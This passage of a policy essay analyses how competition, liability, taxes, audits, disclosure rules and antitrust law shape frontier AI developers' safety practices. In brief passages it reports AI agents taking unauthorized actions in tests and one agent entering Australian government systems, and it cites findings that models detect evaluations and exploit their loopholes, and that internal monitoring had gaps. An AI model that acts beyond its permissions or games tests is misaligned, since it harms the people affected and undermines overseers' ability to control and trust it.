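The strength of Sacks's objection depends on the rule. A $20 million audit would cost a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue 0.05 percent of that revenue, and one with $100 million 20 percent. But in a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. This would mainly affect the leaders, which use their models for much of that work. It could still protect them if it also applied to the companies trying to catch up.

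The appeals also had financial costs for the developers. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that AI shares fell in the days after the September essay. Altman said that OpenAI would delay going public because of safety concerns, although Hindustan Times reports that sceptics suspected financial reasons. The developers warned about their own product, whereas the makers of leaded petrol had insisted that theirs was safe. A warning can be sincere and also help the company that gives it, and the company's motive doesn't determine whether the warning is true.

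### Trapped, protecting a reputation or making excuses

Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, told Hindustan Times that the companies' leaders are well-meaning people trapped in a race to the bottom. If Martin and Tegmark are right, a developer would probably hold back only when its rivals do or when it is far ahead.

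OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work on their own, so rivalry doesn't rule out a delay of a few weeks, though it might rule out a delay of a year. A developer with a two-month lead could give up six weeks and stay ahead, and even a developer without a lead might lose few customers in that time. Gan's model allows for restraint by a single developer but predicts that it does much less good than a common rule.

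The clearest sign of a trap would be a developer that wanted to keep waiting but stopped when a rival launched. Internal messages could show this. In its statements about its summer pauses, OpenAI does not give a rival's launch as a reason for resuming work.

Concern for reputation would explain why OpenAI did so much after the Hugging Face attack, which the whole industry was watching. It explains the Astra slowdown less well, because that began with test results only OpenAI had seen. Outsiders learn of a pause only if the developer announces it or somebody leaks it, so any list of known pauses will make developers look more concerned with publicity than they may be.

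A developer can also worry about its reputation with future staff. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If Amodei is right, competition for staff encourages responsible practices even where competition for customers doesn't.

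Precautions that outsiders can't see would be a better test. METR and Redwood's findings suggest that OpenAI's internal monitoring had gaps. OpenAI may have paid less attention to precautions that were hidden from outsiders, or the monitoring may have been new and difficult. In June, an OpenAI agent researching health spending got into Australian government systems, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell the authorities. The delay looks like an attempt to avoid bad publicity, unless OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed its agents' past activity after July.

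If rivalry is an excuse, we should expect developers to cite it even when being careful would put them at almost no disadvantage. Anthropic and Irregular had no competitive reason to leave a test system online. Haste may have contributed to the mistake, but a company with no rivals could have made it too. The Raines allege that OpenAI could have used technology it already had to block conversations about self-harm. If that is true, competition didn't prevent that precaution either. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety, told Mills that companies should simply stop using their vast computing power to improve their models, and that employees who take part "are doing something wrong".

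Another test is whether a developer supports binding rules. One that is trapped by competition should welcome a rule that binds all developers, while one that uses its rivals as an excuse should resist it, because it would then have to be careful. By December 2026 both Amodei and Altman were asking for enforceable or shared limits, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that competition is an excuse. But asking commits them to little while a law is unlikely, and Axios reported that Congress had passed nothing in the eleven weeks after the first essay. Their response when a burdensome bill comes close to passing will be more informative.

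On this evidence, rivalry has clearly influenced what the two companies promise. Its effect on the safeguards they use is plausible but unproven, and competitive pressure has not been strong enough to prevent short delays.

### Comparing companies

Developers that sell to the same customers face much the same competition. If one is far more careful than another, competition can't be forcing both to the same standard. Independent ratings could show how large these differences are. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Tegmark, grades developers' safety practices. Since Tegmark also campaigns for stricter rules, a second rater with different views would make the grades more convincing.

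Changes over time would reveal more than a single set of grades. Suppose a developer's score falls from 80 to 70 in the six months after a rival overtakes it, while the scores of developers whose positions haven't changed fall by an average of 3 points. The best estimate is then that being overtaken lowered the developer's score by 7 points. With so few frontier developers, one unusual company could produce such a result, so researchers would need to see it happen several times.

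The rater would also have to assess promises and practice separately. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a promise, kept its existing safeguards and began to publish more about its risks. Its overall grade could have gone up or down, depending on how much weight the rater gave each.

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without permission in 10 of 122 test runs. According to UA.News, some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as intended, which may have led agents to look for workarounds. The sample is too small to rank the two companies. If each had 61 runs, with unauthorized actions in 4 for one and 6 for the other, chance could easily explain the difference. If the same rates, about 7 and 10 percent, held over 2,000 runs each, the difference would be too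 large to put down to chance.

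## Rules that change which practices survive

In the first example, a firm keeps using the careless method as long as it pays for less than 40 percent of the expected harm. A government can raise that share through damages or taxes, or it can ban the careless method and punish firms that still use it. Damages require a court that can trace the harm after an accident, while a ban requires a regulator who knows beforehand which methods are careless.

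### Firms that cannot pay

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took care. The court has to decide only who caused the harm and how large it was, not which precautions were reasonable. A firm that could always pay would choose the careful method.

Steven Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* why this fails when a firm could do more harm than it can pay for. Suppose the firm in the example has 100 million in assets and an accident would do 500 million of harm. The firm can lose only its 100 million, so with a 1 percent chance of an accident each year, it expects to pay 1 million a year. That is less than the 2 million the careless method saves it, so it stays careless, even though a court would order it to pay in full.

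| Most the firm can pay | Expected payment per year | Cheaper method for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | Careless |
| 200 million | 2 million | No difference |
| 300 million | 3 million | Careful |
| 500 million | 5 million | Careful |

Taking care is cheaper for the firm only if it can pay more than *K*/*p*, where *K* is the yearly saving from skipping care and *p* is the yearly chance of an accident. If the accident were ten times rarer and did ten times as much harm, the expected harm would be the same, but this threshold would be ten times higher, at 2 billion.

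A government could require firms to have at least 200 million in assets before they may sell the product. This would keep out small firms, including careful ones. It would work only if a large company couldn't move its riskiest product into a subsidiary with few assets.

Compulsory insurance could supply the missing 100 million instead. If the insurer knew which method a firm used, it would charge a careless firm at least 1 million a year for this cover and a careful firm almost nothing. The premium and the 1 million that the careless firm already expects to lose would together cancel its saving, and requiring more than 100 million of cover would make care cheaper.

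If the insurer can't tell which method a firm uses, compulsory insurance can make firms less careful. A firm with 300 million in assets and no insurance would choose the careful method. With full insurance at a premium that didn't depend on its method, the same firm would save 2 million by using the careless method and lose nothing in an accident. The rule therefore depends on insurers who can inspect AI developers and are willing to cover them.

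Courts can also use a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it was careless. Suppose the careful method still left a 0.5 percent chance of the accident. Under strict liability, switching to it would halve the firm's expected payment, which justifies the extra 2 million only if the firm can pay more than 400 million. Under negligence, switching would remove the payment entirely, so 200 million would be enough. A negligence rule can therefore work better for firms with limited assets if courts can recognise carelessness, which is hard when the technology is new and experts disagree about which precautions work.

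In the US, most claims against AI developers rely on general liability law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would allow lawsuits against the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking by those agents. The bills would help companies attacked by an agent they never bought, if they could trace the attack.

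The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company like PocketOS that lost its business records.

### Damages for a disaster that hasn't happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposed making the developer pay before a catastrophe, when its system causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse. The court would award the victims ordinary compensation and add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer had taken. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would require neither.

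Suppose a fault in an AI system has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million a year. If the developer had to pay $5 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, its expected payment would also be $100 million a year, and it would pay while it was still in business.

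But $5 billion is 500 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that courts should rarely award punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation. At that limit, the developer in the example would pay at most $90 million in punitive damages, less than 2 percent of the expected harm from the catastrophe.

The court would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If one expert put it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the right award would be $5 billion by the first estimate and $50 million by the second. And the method works only if dangerous systems cause smaller accidents first. If a model behaved well until it was powerful enough to do irreversible harm, there would be no earlier accident for a court to act on.

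### Taxing the danger

A tax can reach a firm before any accident. In the first example, a yearly tax of 5 million, equal to the expected harm, would make the careless method the dearer one. Even a firm with few assets would feel it, because the government would collect a moderate sum every year instead of an impossible one after a disaster. (A tax equal to the harm can do damage if the firm is a monopolist that already sells too little.)

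The government has to know how much harm to charge for. It can measure the smoke from a chimney, but the danger of a new AI system depends on how it will behave in situations nobody has tried. The developer usually knows more about the danger than the regulator and has a reason to understate it.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) argues that a tax equal to the expected harm would work in principle, but fails if the regulator can't observe what developers believe about their own systems. Suppose one developer correctly believes its system has a 1 percent chance of doing 500 million of harm, and another correctly believes its own has a 10 percent chance. The taxes should be 5 million and 50 million, but a regulator who can't tell the developers apart might charge each 27.5 million. The first would then withhold a product worth 20 million that it should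 have released, and the second would release one worth 30 million that it should have withheld. Asking the developers wouldn't help, because both would claim to have the safer system.

Liability avoids this difficulty because the court charges for harm that has already occurred. Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval was enough by itself. When tests are cheap, combining compulsory tests with liability comes close to the best outcome for society, even if developers can't pay for all the harm. The developer learns about the danger from the test and has a reason to act on it because it is liable for harm.

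Frontier AI is a harder case because the tests are imperfect. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a dangerous model passes a test, the developer may even become more willing to release the model.

The proposals in Congress closest to such a tax address costs that are easier to measure than danger. According to Crowell & Moring, one proposal would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. This could correct the price of electricity, but a careless developer would pay as much as a careful one with the same data centre.

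### Standards and the price of breaking them

A safety standard works if breaking it costs more than it saves. If *q* is the chance that the regulator catches a violation and *F* is the penalty, a firm that cares only about money complies when

*q* × *F* > *K*

The standard can therefore work without anyone putting a value on the harm, but the regulator has to know what to require. According to Bengio and colleagues, policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen before they act.

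Partly for this reason, the main laws on frontier AI don't specify how safe a model must be. They mostly require developers to assess dangers, write down how they will handle them and report what goes wrong.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general models | Developers that supply such models in the EU | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
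| California's SB 53 (2025) | Mainly frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
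| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | First deadline on 31 December 2026 |

The penalties differ far more than the duties. Suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue could save $50 million by skipping a required test. A single $1 million state penalty would not deter it, even if detection were certain. The EU could fine it up to $1.2 billion, so at the maximum fine a 5 percent chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. The states' laws can still have some effect through bad publicity, and a developer that breaks its own published framework gives plaintiffs useful evidence.

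State laws now commonly require safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). New California laws from 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors. This may help buyers and regulators identify qualified auditors, but it doesn't make developers choose strict ones.

A regulator that can stop a release doesn't need to calculate a fine. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democrat Lori Trahan in the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Suspension would work even against a developer with few assets, but only if the secretary learned of the danger in time and was willing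 to confront a company the government might depend on.

The Act had not become law by early December. Trahan was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, but Donald Trump, who opposes strict rules, could still veto a bill.

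### Who checks the developer

The White House Accord depends on audits. Its six signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and an independent board committee oversees the results. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

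At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice if a company does nothing.

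A company that does the minimum will be harder to notice. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes no common testing method or auditor. Each developer could therefore pass a different test, and the results might not be comparable. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that independent auditing would remain under the companies' control until they had settled and published the details. The Accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan predicts it won't slow the race.

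An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how to make audits stricter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system on randomly selected factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

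AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Checking the auditors would be harder, though, because two experts may honestly disagree about how dangerous an AI model is, whereas a second auditor can remeasure a chimney's emissions and get the same answer. Such checks would work best for questions with clear answers, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised or recorded every action its agents took.

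### Making incidents public

Disclosure rules leave careless practices legal but make them easier for others to punish. Restaurant hygiene grades gave diners a reason to avoid dirty kitchens, although the grades' effect on illness is disputed. When a practice harms people other than customers, insurers, courts and regulators need the information more than customers do.

The most useful disclosures may be reports of near misses, which companies have a commercial reason to hide. Suppose ten developers each have one near miss a year. A developer that learns only from its own would need ten years to collect ten cases, but if all ten share their reports, each would have ten cases after one year. A law can reduce the competitive disadvantage of reporting by requiring competitors to report too.

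A developer can still avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. One that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that barely monitors them, so a simple count makes the careful developer look worse. Regulators should require monitoring as well as reports, and treat an unusually low number of reported incidents as a reason to check.

### Why rivals may not agree to slow down

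Competing developers could also agree to be careful. In the example based on Choi and colleagues' model, each firm would earn more if both tested before release, so each would sign an agreement to do so. But courts applying antitrust law are suspicious of competitors who agree to sell less or later, and the higher profits would look to them like evidence of a cartel.

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. But when competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering any justification. A joint pause could fall into this category, because the developers would be agreeing not to make or release products.

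Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety as one. In an earlier case, an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in the sale.

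The legal risk depends on how developers design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop work on it and notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. Letting each company decide for itself whether to pause carries little legal risk, but each may doubt that the others will join. A binding contract would remove that doubt but greatly increase the legal risk, because the features that would make a pause reliable, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also the clearest evidence of an agreement. Felstead considers it more defensible for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, though one company's failed test would still limit what its rivals could sell.

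On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make them, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that their main evidence is Amodei's essay of 12 September and the supportive replies his rivals posted the same day. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but they say a joint slowdown would give subscribers less for their money.

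Subscribers would not necessarily lose from a slower race. Gan points out that a common limit on research would free computing power for serving customers. They might get faster or cheaper access to existing models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model has no prices, however, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall.

### A narrow exemption or a licence for a cartel

Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Current and former antitrust officials doubt that developers need one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security.

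Much of this disagreement comes from treating information sharing and coordination on timing as the same thing. In 2014, the antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq explains that this is a useful precedent for developers to warn each other about a newly discovered weakness, but does not settle whether they may coordinate release dates or the pace of their research. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that a federal law on joint research also offers only partial protection.

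A bill in Congress would protect the first kind of cooperation. In September, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, said the bill, by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Lawmakers had reportedly added it to the annual defence bill. As described, it would not let companies agree to slow down.

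Legal uncertainty can discourage even harmless cooperation. Just Security argues that a busy researcher who finds a flaw that also affects a rival's model may not bother to warn the rival if company lawyers must first review whether that is legal. Legal review may be hardest for small companies with few lawyers. Clear guidance on such warnings would therefore do some good at little risk to competition.

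Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. An exemption meant for safety could also lead to higher prices. Executives who meet every month to discuss release dates will learn about each other's plans, and each can then raise prices with less fear that a rival is about to launch something better.

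Controlling the safety threshold could be just as valuable. aicentral argues in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set the threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Suppose three large developers agree that every new model must pass a test that takes 60 days on equipment only they own. The test might be a sensible precaution, but a small competitor would also need its rivals' permission to sell its model.

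Antitrust law can also prevent harm. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A broad exemption for "safety cooperation" might have protected that agreement. Roger Alford, a former official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that AI developers could face similar charges if they agreed not to adopt a safety measure.

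An exemption should therefore cover specific actions, not everything companies call safety. It could allow a joint delay only after an independent body had found a defined danger, and end the delay once tests showed that developers had dealt with it. It could also bar companies from discussing prices or customers. Publishing the agreement would let smaller competitors challenge it. The government would still have to decide which tests to trust.

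Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. Companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring with each other, so they would not need an exemption. The law would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary agreement. But Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

### The case against new rules

Some critics think the market and existing law already give developers enough reason to be careful. Clubic reports Mark Zuckerberg's argument that customers will never buy a dangerous product, so a developer that doesn't control its models' behaviour will fall behind. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, has said that existing laws already apply to dangerous and defective AI products, though she doesn't rely on the market as Zuckerberg does.

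Zuckerberg's argument is reasonable for faults that customers notice. It doesn't cover the image generator whose users want a weaker filter, or a rare disaster that mostly hurts strangers. Khan's argument is stronger because general laws on negligence and defective products can adapt to a new technology without waiting for Congress. But those laws still can't make a developer pay money it doesn't have, which is the problem Shavell described.

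Another objection is that inconsistent state laws burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states. Matt Schruers, who runs a trade association for technology companies, made this argument at a debate in December 2026. He gave the example that some laws require a company to verify its users' ages, while others restrict the personal information it could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

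His association estimates that replacing state AI laws with a single national approach would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also provides little evidence about whether the national rules should be strict, because a single strict law could remove most of the inconsistency that Schruers complained about.

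Without a single national law, states can try different rules at the same time. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, argued in the same debate that this can show Congress which ones work. He opposed a proposal to block state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". But nobody learns much if all 50 states make the same mistake. A state also can't do much about a model that people can download from elsewhere.

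The revenue thresholds in California and New York protect small developers from most of the cost, but they also exempt careless ones. This exemption matters more for dangerous models with published weights, which can spread no matter how little the developer earns, than for chatbots, since a small company has few users to harm.

Regulated companies may also capture the regulator. They have the experts, the data and a strong interest in every detail, while each member of the public has little reason to follow a technical consultation. The Accord makes this easier because its signatories will meet to write the standards. Liability is probably harder to capture, because a company would have to influence many judges and juries instead of one agency. But the company can still lobby for a law that limits damages.

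Strict rules in one country might also help its rivals abroad. But a rule can reach foreign developers if it applies to everything sold in the country, as the EU's does. A foreign developer that ignores the EU's rules can't legally offer customers there a cheaper model. This doesn't stop a government from using such a model in its own army, though, or a criminal from downloading one.

Amodei proposes an agreement between governments, starting with a ban on the most obviously dangerous uses. Huamani and Chan report that he considers shared testing before release harder to achieve, and a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves harder still. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up little strategic advantage. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, calls such cooperation "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the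 world. She suggests that governments hold developers more responsible for the risks, or limit the electricity and water their data centres can use.

Delay itself can be harmful. Suppose a new AI system would save 10,000 lives a year by improving diagnosis, and a rule delays it by three months. About 2,500 people die because of the delay. If the rule also reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, it saves more lives than are lost, in expectation, as long as the reduction is greater than 1 in 40,000.

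Nobody can measure a reduction in risk as small as 1 in 40,000, even though it seems enough to justify a delay. A regulator could therefore defend almost any rule by claiming that it lowers the risk by that much, and the companies could deny it just as easily. The rule should instead be judged by something people can check, such as whether it finds faults that developers then fix. If a three-month test has found nothing in ten models that later proved to have serious faults, the regulator should replace it. The regulator could also let doctors use the new system for diagnosis while tests continue on the version that can act on its own, which would save many of the 2,500 lives without releasing the most dangerous features.
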